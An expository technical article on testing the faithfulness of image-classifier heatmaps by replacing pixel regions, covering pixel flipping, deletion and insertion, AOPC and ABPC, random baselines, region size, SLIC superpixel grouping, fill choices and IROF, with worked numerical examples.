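# Replacing image regions to test explanations: how many pixels, how grouped, filled with what, and what blurring does to the result

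## What does replacing parts of an image tell us about an explanation?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixels and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, such as sheep, cow and boat. It learns millions of numbers from labelled examples, but these can't be read as a reason for calling a particular picture a sheep. Explanation methods try to supply that reason afterwards. For images, they mostly produce a heatmap (also called a saliency map or attribution map), which gives each pixel or region a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a network that detected a cow in a photograph of a flock of sheep. The heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

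Different methods for computing heatmaps can mark different places in the same picture for the same network. We should choose between them based on how faithful their heatmaps are. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it picks out every region with a substantial influence on the output and leaves out the rest. A faithful heatmap need not look sensible. Poolpol and colleagues work with breast MRI scans, where a heatmap may mark a lesion closely even though altering the lesion hardly changes the prediction, and where a faithful heatmap may show that the network relies on something no radiologist would accept. Petsiuk and colleagues make a similar point with a car on a road. If the network recognises cars partly by the road, a test that rewards heatmaps for staying inside the car's outline gives the correct heatmap a lower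 score.

There is also no known correct explanation to compare a heatmap with. Writing one down would take an expert who already understood how the network decides, as Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) note in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*. But we can test a heatmap by replacing the parts of the picture it ranks highest, running the network again, and measuring how far the score falls. This test needs no human annotation and is still the standard one. *Learn to Rank* (2026) applies it to vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches, and *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies it to a model that writes text about pictures.

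### Pixel flipping on handwritten digits

The test in this form goes back to Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They had devised a new kind of heatmap, made by passing the network's final score backwards and sharing it out layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. To check it, they used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel is either ink or paper. Ink was coded as 1 and paper as −1, so the obvious way to "remove" a pixel was to multiply it by −1, which swaps ink and paper.

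One test used images of 1,011 threes and 983 fours, flipping the highest-scoring pixels first and tracking the average prediction as the flips accumulated. The prediction for the true digit fell sharply. It fell only very slowly when the flipping began with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero, so the heatmap had separated the pixels that strongly affected the prediction from those that had little effect. Some of the influential pixels were blank background. The open left side of a 3 is part of what distinguishes it from an 8, and flipping the highest-scoring blank pixels turned the 3 into an 8.

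The set-up was unusually clean because a flipped pixel still holds a value that is ordinary for a digit image. Bach and colleagues had also trained the network with 10% salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white specks), so its training images already contained scattered wrong pixels.

No such operation exists for photographs, because a shade of green has no opposite that means "absent". Inverting a patch gives its negative, with every edge still in place. Painting the patch grey works only in some pictures. Bach and colleagues warned that a grey box may hide a flower well enough but will barely change a grey road or a koala's fur.

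### The procedure for photographs

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, generalised pixel flipping to colour images. Let $f(x)$ be the score that the classifier gives image $x$ for the class in question. Divide the image into $L$ regions and let the heatmap sort them into an order $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L$, most relevant first. From here on only the order counts; the size of the heatmap's numbers plays no further part. Let $g$ be a function that returns the image with one region replaced. Then

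$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\left(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\right) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, L.$$

Each step starts from the image produced by the previous step, so the replacements accumulate. The order is called MoRF (most relevant first) when step $k$ replaces $r_k$, and LeRF (least relevant first) when it replaces $r_{L+1-k}$. In their main experiments, $g$ filled squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours. The formula allows other choices of $g$, which causes much of the trouble with the test.

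Two numbers summarise the curves. The area over the perturbation curve, AOPC, is the average fall in the score across the MoRF steps:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\left(x^{(0)}\right) - f\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\right) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over all test images. The area between the perturbation curves, ABPC, compares the two orders with each other:

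$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\right) - f\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\right) \right\rangle$$

Large values are good in both cases. If the heatmap is right and the replacement works as intended, the MoRF curve drops immediately, while the LeRF curve stays high until the last few regions are replaced.

Take a picture with three regions and a starting score of 0.90.

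| Regions replaced | MoRF score | LeRF score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The drops in the MoRF column are 0, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.70. They add up to 1.55, and dividing by four (the untouched image counts as a step) gives an AOPC of 0.3875. The gaps between the columns are 0, 0.28, 0.45 and 0. They add up to 0.73, and dividing by four again gives an ABPC of 0.1825. The columns agree in the first row, where no region has been replaced, and in the last, where every region has, because the order of replacement makes no difference there.

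### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the other common form of the test, which uses two measures called deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels in order, starting with the most important, and measures the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction removed, so a low value is good. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred canvas and restores the real pixels in the same order, so a high value is good. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) extends both measures to models that predict a quantity instead of a class.

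In the example, the deletion and insertion scores are closely related to the measures above. If the area is taken as the plain average, the deletion score is the mean of the four MoRF scores, 0.5125, which is 0.90 minus the AOPC. Restoring the most relevant region to an emptied picture produces the same image as replacing the two least relevant regions in the intact one, so the insertion curve is the LeRF curve read backwards, and its average is 0.695. The insertion score minus the deletion score is 0.1825, which equals the ABPC. *Learn to Rank* reports this difference as a measure of faithfulness in its own right.

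The equality holds only if both tests run to the end with the same fill. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant colour but inserted pixels into a heavily blurred copy of the picture, so their two scores come from different kinds of damaged image.

### The random-order baseline

A single pixel-flipping score means little on its own because it depends on the picture as well as the heatmap. For some pictures, the model soon stops predicting the original class whichever regions are replaced first, while for others it keeps predicting that class to the end. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) gives an example of two pictures whose heatmaps get the same score, although one heatmap does better than most of the possible orderings for its picture and the other is only average.

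The usual remedy is to replace the regions in random order as well and compare the results. Suppose that in the example replacing only the middle-ranked region gives 0.77, and replacing the top and bottom ones together gives 0.50. The average curve over all six possible orders is then 0.90, 0.75, 0.55, 0.20, with an AOPC of 0.30. Random replacement therefore accounts for 0.30 of the heatmap's 0.3875, and the heatmap's ordering adds only 0.0875.

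Real margins can be just as small. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a crop disease classifier, has two kinds of heatmap, with insertion scores of 0.932 and 0.925. These high scores are only slightly above the 0.902 for a random order.

A heatmap can also do worse than random. Samek and colleagues used the same classifier to test sensitivity maps, which record how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would change the score, on two collections of scene photographs. The maps did better than random on MIT Places, which had supplied the training images, at least in the first steps, but worse than random on SUN397. They attributed the SUN397 result to its pictures lying outside the range of images on which the classifier had learned to give sensible results.

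Eiras-Franco and colleagues prefer comparing against the reversed order rather than a random one. For a data table with ten variables, they could try all 3,628,800 possible orderings. Subtracting the score of the reversed ordering ranked 85% of pairs of explanations correctly, and matching that took more than six random orderings. ABPC applies the same idea to images, so it has some support beyond convenience.

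### What a falling score can mean

If the score falls steeply, and faster in the heatmap's order than in a random order, the replaced regions may have held the evidence for the class. But the altered image, with its grey squares or coloured static, may also be so unlike the training images that the network's output for it is close to arbitrary. Pixel flipping produces many such off-distribution images, and we cannot tell the two causes apart from the curve alone.

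*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the second effect can get. A standard network correctly classified 76.68% of the clean test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When Hooker and colleagues replaced 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was evidently still in the images, but the original network could not use it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and may use evidence that the original did not. Even so, the fall to 0.5% is not a measure of lost information.

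They also built an artificial case in which only four of sixteen features were known to carry information, and tested a ranking that deliberately put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even while only useless features were being removed, so the worst possible explanation scored well. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed and only the useful ones were left to remove.

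*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) lists the problem among the "most fatal flaws" of pixel flipping. It finds that the curves fall both because information is lost and because pixels cut off from their surroundings look odd. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, repeats the warning.

In the three-region example, a harsher fill might change the MoRF scores to 0.90, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and the LeRF scores to 0.90, 0.35, 0.22, 0.20. The AOPC then rises from 0.3875 to 0.50, suggesting a better heatmap even though the heatmap hasn't changed. The ABPC falls to 0.0175 because the network's score now drops sharply whichever region is replaced first.

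When Poolpol and colleagues painted patches of the breast scans black in random order, the deletion score was 0.355. The methods they compared scored between 0.346 and 0.358. They then made the transformer skip the chosen patches, which required no fill. The random order now scored 0.512 and the two best methods 0.336, although the network and the heatmaps were the same in both runs. Anyone who had seen only the black-fill results would have concluded that the heatmaps were hardly better than chance.

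A steep drop in the score can mislead even when the fill looks natural. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues filled the gaps by inpainting, which continues the surrounding colours into them. They ranked the pixels by integrated gradients, a method that adds up the network's sensitivities along a path from a reference image to the real one. Replacing the top-ranked 10% of pixels in a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog removed most of its score, but the photograph looked almost unchanged. The ranking had found pixels to which the network is overly sensitive, so the steep drop did not show that the dog had disappeared. It is debatable whether this counts against the heatmap, since those pixels do influence the output.

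### What a good replacement would do

According to Samek and colleagues (2015), a good replacement effectively removes the information in a region, adds no spurious structure, and keeps the image close to natural ones without badly disturbing their statistics. Petsiuk and colleagues give an example of spurious structure. Pixels restored to a plain canvas may happen to form an oval, which the classifier may then report as a balloon.

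Removing a region's content conflicts with keeping the image natural. A fill that barely changes the region removes almost nothing, while random static removes the content but looks nothing like a photograph. Samek and colleagues proposed ABPC partly to judge this balance, and used it to compare four fills. ABPC is large only when replacing relevant regions destroys the evidence for the class and replacing irrelevant regions preserves it.

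Anyone who runs the test on photographs therefore has to decide how many pixels to replace, how to group them, and what to replace them with. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) lists these three questions together. The choices were trivial for the digits, where the test flipped single pixels to the opposite value. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, as *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) points out, so replacing one pixel removes almost no information. Pixels have to be replaced in groups, and the larger the group, the more the result depends on what replaces it.

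## How many pixels should be replaced, per step and in total?

A tester who replaces pixels in groups must choose how many pixels to replace at each step and what share of the image to replace in total. If each region holds $m$ of the image's $P$ pixels and the test replaces $K$ regions, the final share is $Km/P$. Halving the region size therefore doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same share. The test runs the classifier $K+1$ times per image, including once on the original.

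### The 2015 protocol in numbers

In their 2015 experiments, Samek and colleagues used non-overlapping squares of 9 × 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image (which implies an image of 227 × 227 pixels). They replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares, or 15.7% of the image. Because the fill was random, they repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets, a number they chose with running time in mind, since two configurations of the test took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

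One configuration requires about five million runs of the classifier (5,040 × 10 × 100). Other region sizes give very different step counts. Many vision transformers divide a 224 × 224 picture into 16 × 16 patches, like those in the table.

| Region | Share of the image | Steps to reach 15.7% | Steps to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel (of 224 × 224) | 0.002% | 7,878 | 50,176 |
| 9 × 9 square (of 227 × 227) | 0.157% | 100 | about 636 |
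| 16 × 16 patch (of 224 × 224) | 0.51% | about 31 | 196 |
| 32 × 32 block (of 224 × 224) | 2.04% | about 8 | 49 |

So the share of the picture replaced in 100 steps depends on the region size. With 16 × 16 patches, 100 steps replace 51% of the picture, more than three times the share in the 2015 protocol. AOPC values from the two set-ups aren't comparable, because the 2015 protocol averages the fall over the first sixth of the picture and the 16 × 16 set-up averages it over half.

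### Why not one pixel at a time?

The most obvious reason to replace patches rather than single pixels is computing time. At the speed of the 2015 workstation, replacing every pixel one at a time would have taken more than a year per configuration, compared with about a day and a half for the 196 patches. Faster hardware shortens both times by the same factor.

The early steps of a single-pixel test remove almost no information, but they add isolated dots with an abrupt change of colour around each one. Such patterns are rare in photographs, and convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, respond strongly to them.

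VGG-16, a convolutional network used in many of these experiments, begins with filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels. A solid 9 × 9 square overlaps 121 positions of such a filter. If the same 81 pixels are so far apart that no filter position covers two of them, they overlap 729 positions, so replacing them disturbs about six times as much of the first layer's output.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) found this problem with VGG-16 on ImageNet, where removing random pixels changed the output about as much as removing the pixels that several heatmaps ranked highest. The paper attributes this to the many scattered artefacts that random removal creates. It therefore removes the least relevant pixels first and looks for heatmaps that leave the output nearly unchanged. According to *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), filling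 regions with constant colours or noise triggers such artefacts more easily than blurring them, because it creates sharper colour contrasts.

### Separating scattered pixels from lost information

If scattered dots lower the score by themselves, a heatmap made of dots has an unfair advantage. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* tested this on 224 × 224-pixel ImageNet pictures by masking pixels in the order given by six kinds of heatmap and in random order. Early in the test, random masking lowered the score faster than masking in the order given by Grad-CAM, a method that builds a coarse, smooth heatmap from a late layer of the network. Random masking lost this advantage as the masked share grew.

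Plain gradients, deconvolution and guided backpropagation beat the other three methods throughout. All three trace the output back to individual pixels. Their highest-ranked pixels are isolated from one another, while those of the other methods, including Grad-CAM, are next to each other.

This ordering could also arise because the dotted heatmaps are better, so a further experiment kept the location of the masked pixels roughly constant and varied how scattered they were. It took the $N$ pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, with $N$ between 15,000 and 30,000 of the 50,176 pixels, and masked $n$ of them at random. On average, a fraction $n/N$ of the masked pixels also belongs to Grad-CAM's top $n$, and Grad-CAM ranks the rest lower.

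Random selection inside Grad-CAM's area lowered the score more than Grad-CAM's own order did, and more than random masking across the whole picture. If only the lost information mattered and Grad-CAM's ranking were right, random selection inside the area should have lowered the score less than Grad-CAM's order. Both the location of the masked pixels and their scattering seem to contribute to the drop.

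The advantage over Grad-CAM was largest near $n = N/2$. This fits the idea of scattering, because two neighbouring pixels in a random mask differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the masked fraction, and this probability peaks at $p = 1/2$. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two curves have to meet at $n = 0$ and $n = N$ whatever causes the gap between them. A poor ranking within Grad-CAM's area could also produce part of the gap. *A Unified Study* acknowledges that changing the location, isolation or number of masked pixels affects the others.

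*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) also supports this reading. It perturbed pictures with noise patterns and found that the smoother patterns were less likely to change the classifier's decision.

### A large step can still consist of single pixels

Taking bigger steps doesn't avoid the problem in the usual form of deletion and insertion. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) points out that AOPC replaces solid square blocks, whereas deletion replaces the next pixels in the ranking wherever they lie. *Poly-CAM* (2022), for example, uses 224 steps of 224 pixels each. Depending on the heatmap, each step's pixels may form a patch about 15 pixels wide or 224 separate dots.

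Step size only determines how often the tester measures the score. Once the tester has replaced 20% of the pixels in a given order, the picture is the same whether that took 20 steps or 10,000. But replacing larger regions changes which pictures the classifier receives.

Measuring less often costs little accuracy in most cases. If a score falls steadily from 0.90 to 0 and the tester joins 100 equal steps with straight lines, the error in the area under the curve can't exceed 0.0045. Real curves sometimes rise as well as fall, so this is only a guide. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, give a guarantee that needs no such assumption. They train a network to produce heatmaps that score well on insertion, and measuring the whole curve during training would be infeasible. They therefore measure it at $n$ randomly chosen points. For scores between 0 and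 1, their result implies that the estimated area misses the true one by more than $t$ with a probability of at most

$$2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With 200 points, the estimate lies within 0.1 of the true area at least 96% of the time, even in the worst case. Estimating the area therefore doesn't require all 50,176 measurements, though this guarantee is too loose for comparing heatmaps whose scores differ by 0.01.

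Very large pictures are an exception. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) tests heatmaps on ordinary 224 × 224 pictures in steps of 1%, or 502 pixels. In a picture 8,192 pixels wide, a 1% step would remove about 671,000 pixels. The object that decides the prediction in the paper's artificial scenes can be as small as 16 × 16 pixels, so the first step can remove all of it. Every heatmap that ranks the object anywhere in its top 1% would then get the same curve.

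Danese and colleagues therefore space their steps logarithmically on large images, with many tiny steps at the start. This also gives the first pixels replaced more weight in the average. If the points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 100% of the picture, half of them fall below 1%, so the first 1% of the picture counts as much as the rest. For microscope slides of tissue with billions of pixels, Danese and colleagues remove only the highest-ranked 0.1% to 10% of the tissue patches.

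### What large regions lose

Larger solid regions reduce the dot problem and remove enough content to change the score, but the test can no longer check anything finer than a region. Suppose one corner of a 32 × 32 block raises the class score by 0.30 and the opposite corner lowers it by 0.25. Replacing the whole block lowers the score by roughly 0.05 if the effects add up, so the block looks unimportant, and a heatmap that marked both corners correctly gets no credit. Two heatmaps that differ at every pixel also get identical scores if they rank the 49 blocks in the same order.

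Eiras-Franco and colleagues used blocks of 32 × 32 pixels on ImageNet and 4 × 4 on CIFAR, a dataset of small images, and repeated their experiments with single pixels. With single pixels, comparing with the reversed order still gave a higher rank correlation than comparing with one random order, but the gain, between 0.016 and 0.054, was smaller than with blocks. They attribute the smaller gain to block heatmaps being of higher quality, which makes them easier to tell apart from arbitrary orderings.

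### Where should the test stop?

Samek and colleagues stopped after replacing 15.7% of the pixels because, with a fixed fill, they cared mainly about whether a heatmap finds the most relevant regions, and little about how it orders the irrelevant ones. Where replacement stops can determine which heatmap scores better, for example when two heatmaps rank the five equal regions of a picture differently.

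| Regions replaced | Share of the image | Score with heatmap A | Score with heatmap B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

After two regions, heatmap A has an AOPC of 0.283 and heatmap B has 0.233. After all five, A has 0.447 and B has 0.508. Heatmap A ranks one very important region first but another last, while B starts with a less important region and ranks the remaining important ones earlier. A is therefore better for someone who will only look at the brightest spot, while B is the better ranking overall.

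In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) trained a network that masks parts of a picture before classifying it. They compared its masks with occlusion, which makes a heatmap by covering one window of the picture at a time and recording how far the score falls. They averaged the deletion and insertion curves over 500 ImageNet pictures, using 50 steps of 2% of the pixels each. Occlusion did better at first on both, but the new masks overtook it after about 20% of the pixels. On insertion, occlusion regained the lead at about 60%.

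Over the full range, the masks scored slightly better than occlusion on insertion (57.46% against 57.20%) and more clearly better on deletion (16.01% against 18.66%, where lower is better). If Formby and colleagues had stopped at 15.7% of the picture, occlusion would have scored better on both.

Integrated gradients shows a similar pattern. In the 2020 review by Samek and colleagues, its curve fell by far the fastest at the start and then leveled off, so stopping the test early makes the method look better than a longer test would.

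The share of pixels replaced varies widely between papers. *Understanding CNNs from excitations* (2022) removes less than 1% of them, on the grounds that a heatmap describes the network's behaviour only near the original picture. Guided backpropagation scores best in this test, but it is also one of the three methods whose scattered dots did well in *A Unified Study*. With so few pixels removed, much of its lead may come from how scattered they are.

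*EvalAttAI* (2023) removes pixels in steps of 5% and stops at 45%. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least relevant pixels first, at 128 levels up to 90%. In a separate test with a different fill, it also reports results at fixed budgets of 10% and 20% of the pixels. *Poly-CAM* continues until no pixels are left.

Running the test until every pixel is replaced can shrink the measured difference between heatmaps. If the score reaches its floor for every heatmap once 30% of the pixels have been replaced, the remaining 70% of the curve is the same for all of them, and an average difference of 0.10 over the first 30% falls to 0.03 over the whole curve. The images in that remaining 70% are also the least like the training data.

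However, stopping early doesn't always make the methods easier to tell apart. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, removing 4% of the important signal changed the predicted class whichever heatmap set the order of removal, so all the methods looked alike. No single stopping point suits every purpose, so the whole curve is more informative than its average, and a ranking is more trustworthy if it holds at several stopping points.

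### Region size, stride and fill in flood detection

The most detailed recent study of region size, *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026), used a network that labels each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background. The data were about 450 images of 512 × 512 pixels from eleven floods. The study varied the settings used to make heatmaps by occlusion, but not the size of the regions in the test used to evaluate a finished heatmap, so its results bear on that test only indirectly.

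They replaced the content of each window and measured the average change in the predicted probability of water over the water pixels outside that window. They tried three window sizes and two strides (the distance from one window to the next), so windows either lay side by side or overlapped by half.

| Window | Share of the image | Windows side by side | Windows overlapping by half |
|---|---|---|---|
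| 8 × 8 | 0.024% | 4,096 | 16,129 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.39% | 256 | 961 |
| 128 × 128 | 6.25% | 16 | 49 |

Each window requires one run of the network, so computing time is proportional to $1/w^2$ for windows of width $w$ placed side by side, and to $1/s^2$ for a stride $s$ at fixed width. Large windows changed the prediction most but gave coarse heatmaps, where one value covered a stretch of river and its banks. Small windows followed the shape of the water but had little effect on the prediction. Overlapping windows made the transitions between squares smoother. Superpixels, which follow the outlines in the image, mixed water and land less often.

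Two shorter papers by the same researchers found the same trade-off on images cut to 256 × 256 pixels, where the largest window covers a quarter of the input. In Schlegel and Hänsch, *On Perturbation-Based XAI for Flood Detection from SAR Images*, the heatmap colour scale for a mean-value fill runs to 0.010 for the largest window, 0.003 for the middle one and 0.0004 for the smallest. From the largest window to the smallest, the area shrinks by a factor of 256 but the scale by only 25. One likely reason is that opposing contributions cancel out inside a large window, an effect that *Survey of Perturbation Approaches for Explainable ML*, also by Schlegel and Hänsch, describes too.

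The fill changed the heatmaps as much as the window did. With 32 × 32 windows, Schlegel and Hänsch compared five fills:

- The lowest value in the image resembles water, which is dark on radar, but is more extreme. It made nearly everything look important, the background more so than the water.
- The average background value made water count as evidence for the prediction in some scenes and against it in others.
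- A constant drawn from the surroundings, or a patch from another image, gave much the same result as the background average, because most of the data is background.
- Shuffling the pixels inside the window highlighted the shoreline.

Some of this also applies to testing heatmaps. A large region mixes contributions, a small one may hardly change the score, and the amount of computation rises in the same way. The magnitudes don't carry over, because occlusion replaces one window in an otherwise intact image, whereas replacements accumulate in pixel flipping. A region too small to matter alone may therefore matter after fifty others have been replaced.

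The study includes a deletion test on 44 images, which bears directly on when to stop replacing pixels. Schlegel and Hänsch could not use Gaussian noise as the fill because the network labelled noisy regions as water whatever they had contained. Instead, they replaced water with the average background value and background with the average water value, and tracked how well the predicted water still matched the reference map.

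For heatmaps made with the lowest-value fill, the match stayed near 0.8 for much of the deletion. It collapsed only after 60% of the image had gone in the scenes with the most water, and after 85% to 95% in scenes with little, because these heatmaps ranked the background first and deletion reached the water late. In scenes where heatmaps made with the background average ranked water first, the match fell to about 0.3 within the first 10% to 30% of the image. In those with only tiny spots of water, it rose again near the end, as deletion removed regions that had counted against the prediction. Stopping at 15.7% would have missed both the collapse at 60% and the late recovery.

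## How should the replaced pixels be grouped?

The grouping determines which pixels are replaced together. It also affects the order of replacement, because the tester has to turn the heatmap's pixel scores into one score per region. Two testers can each divide the same picture into 196 regions and still give the classifier very different images if one uses a grid of squares and the other follows the outlines in the picture.

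### Square grids

A square grid depends only on the size of the picture, so it takes almost no computation, and all its regions have the same area. But the position of the grid lines often matters for small objects. A 16 × 16 pixel object may exactly fill one square of the same size. If it lies eight pixels further right and down, it covers a quarter of each of four squares. Removing it then takes four steps and also removes 768 pixels of background.

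For vision transformers, it also matters whether the replaced squares line up with the model's patches. The transformers tested in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) convert each 16 × 16 patch separately into a token, a list of numbers that the later layers process. Replacing a square that coincides with a patch changes one token. If the square is shifted by eight pixels both horizontally and vertically, replacing it changes four tokens, and each of the four patches keeps three quarters of its original pixels, with an abrupt edge where the replaced part begins.

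If a square coincides with a patch, the tester can also leave out that patch's token, as Poolpol and colleagues did with the breast scans. For regions that cut across patches, Jain and colleagues drop every token the region touches, so the shifted square removes 1,024 pixels instead of 256. This surplus can be large for a single region, though they describe it as slight. In the 28 × 28 grid they also tried, the patches that one square touches cover about twice its area on average. The surplus shrinks as replacements accumulate, because neighbouring squares share patches. A convolutional network in the same experiment loses only the square itself, so the two networks lose different shares of the picture at the same step.

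### SLIC superpixels

The most common alternative is SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), which groups pixels by colour and position together. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, describe it as a repeated search for segment centres. For $n$ segments in a picture of $P$ pixels, it works as follows:

1. Place $n$ centres on a regular grid with spacing $S = \sqrt{P/n}$.
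2. Assign each pixel to the closest centre, counting both colour and position.
3. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres settle.

The usual distance between a pixel and a centre is

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\lambda \, \frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance in pixels, and $\lambda$ is a setting called compactness. Suppose $S = 16$. A pixel lies 6 pixels from centre A, whose colour differs by 20, and 14 pixels from centre B, whose colour differs by 4. With $\lambda = 10$ the distances are 20.3 and 9.6, so the pixel joins B, which has the more similar colour. With $\lambda = 40$ they are 25.0 and 35.2, and it joins A, which is nearer. High compactness therefore produces nearly square segments, while low compactness lets them follow the outlines in the picture.

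SLIC groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, on the assumption that they belong to the same piece of evidence. This assumption can fail for a zebra, because the black and white stripes may fall in different segments although only their pattern identifies the animal. SLIC is fast, but the tester has to choose both $n$ and $\lambda$, and the number of segments it returns can differ from the number requested. Two papers that report using SLIC may therefore have used quite different regions.

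### From pixel scores to a region score

The tester can rank a region by the sum, mean or maximum of its pixel scores. In a square grid, the sum and the mean give the same order because every region has the same area. The two orders can differ when the regions vary in size, as in this picture of 100 pixels.

| Region | Pixels | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Fall in class score when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
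| A | 60 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| C | 30 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The sum gives the order A, B, C, the mean gives B, A, C, and the maximum gives C, B, A. The first of the three steps replaces 60% of the pixels under the sum, 10% under the mean and 30% under the maximum, so the same number of steps can replace very different shares of the image.

The choice of horizontal axis for the curve also affects the result. Suppose the class score starts at 0.90 and the drops in score are additive. The table gives the area under the MoRF curve, with straight lines joining the points. A smaller area is better.

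| Region score | Order | Area by share of steps | Area by share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A, B, C | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Mean | B, A, C | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Maximum | C, B, A | 0.60 | 0.50 |

For the same heatmap, ranking regions by the sum of their pixel scores does best when the axis counts steps, and ranking by the mean does best when it counts pixels. If the scores add up to the true effects, the sum puts first the regions that lower the model's output most per step, and the mean puts first those that lower it most per pixel. The maximum can rank a region first because of a single high-scoring pixel, as it does with region C.

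Jain and colleagues score a region by the mean over its pixels, as do Blücher and colleagues. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) uses the sum. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) describes its region score as a mean, but its formula uses the pixels' absolute values, so a region with one pixel at +3 and another at −3 scores 3 instead of 0.

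### IROF

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, proposed the best-known test built on superpixels, iterative removal of features (IROF). They divide each picture into 300 SLIC segments, rank these by mean score and replace them one after another with the average colour of the whole dataset. They then divide each class score by the original one and take the area over the curve (AOC). For $N$ pictures with $L$ segments each,

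$$\text{IROF} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{AOC}\left( \frac{f(x_j^{(l)})}{f(x_j^{(0)})} \right)_{l=0}^{L}$$

where $x_j^{(l)}$ is picture $j$ after $l$ replacements. In the three-region example, the mean order gives $1 - 0.433/0.90$, or about 0.52. Because of the division, a picture that starts at 0.30 counts as much as one that starts at 0.90. IROF combines the mean with an axis that counts steps, a mismatch that matters little if the segments are similar in size.

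To check the test, Rieger and Hansen replaced the top-ranked 10% of segments in 40 pictures and compared the result with a random choice, using a paired t-test in which a larger $t$ means a clearer difference. For plain gradient heatmaps and the dataset's average colour, $t$ was 5.44 with superpixels, 2.77 with squares and 2.10 with the same number of single pixels. With black instead, $t$ was 1.58 for superpixels and 1.92 for single pixels. Neither is significant at the 5% level, although the paper states that all the values are. For Grad-CAM, superpixels gave high values with both colours (7.81 and 4.73), while blackened single pixels gave −1.75. The negative value fits the earlier finding that scattered random dots can lower the score faster than Grad-CAM's ranking.

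In most of these comparisons, then, superpixels separated heatmaps from random choice more clearly, but a test can do that without measuring faithfulness. Rieger and Hansen also scored a Sobel filter, which marks edges and doesn't use the network. On ResNet-101, a convolutional network, random order scored 61.0, the Sobel filter 74.5 and Grad-CAM, the best method, 77.8. The filter's gain over random order was about four fifths of Grad-CAM's. On pictures of skin lesions, the filter scored 30.3, ahead of plain gradients (25.7) and integrated gradients (29.2). Objects tend to have more edges than their backgrounds, and filling a segment with a flat colour changes a textured segment more than a smooth one, so IROF may give a high score to any heatmap that favours detailed areas.

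A heatmap can also do well on deletion, which replaces single pixels, but poorly on IROF, which replaces whole segments. Gevaert and colleagues, who use about 100 segments and run IROF in both MoRF and LeRF order, point out that this can happen when a heatmap finds the few pixels that affect the network most but ranks regions badly. They prefer regions for some purposes because heatmaps that do well on them are likely to be less noisy and easier to read.

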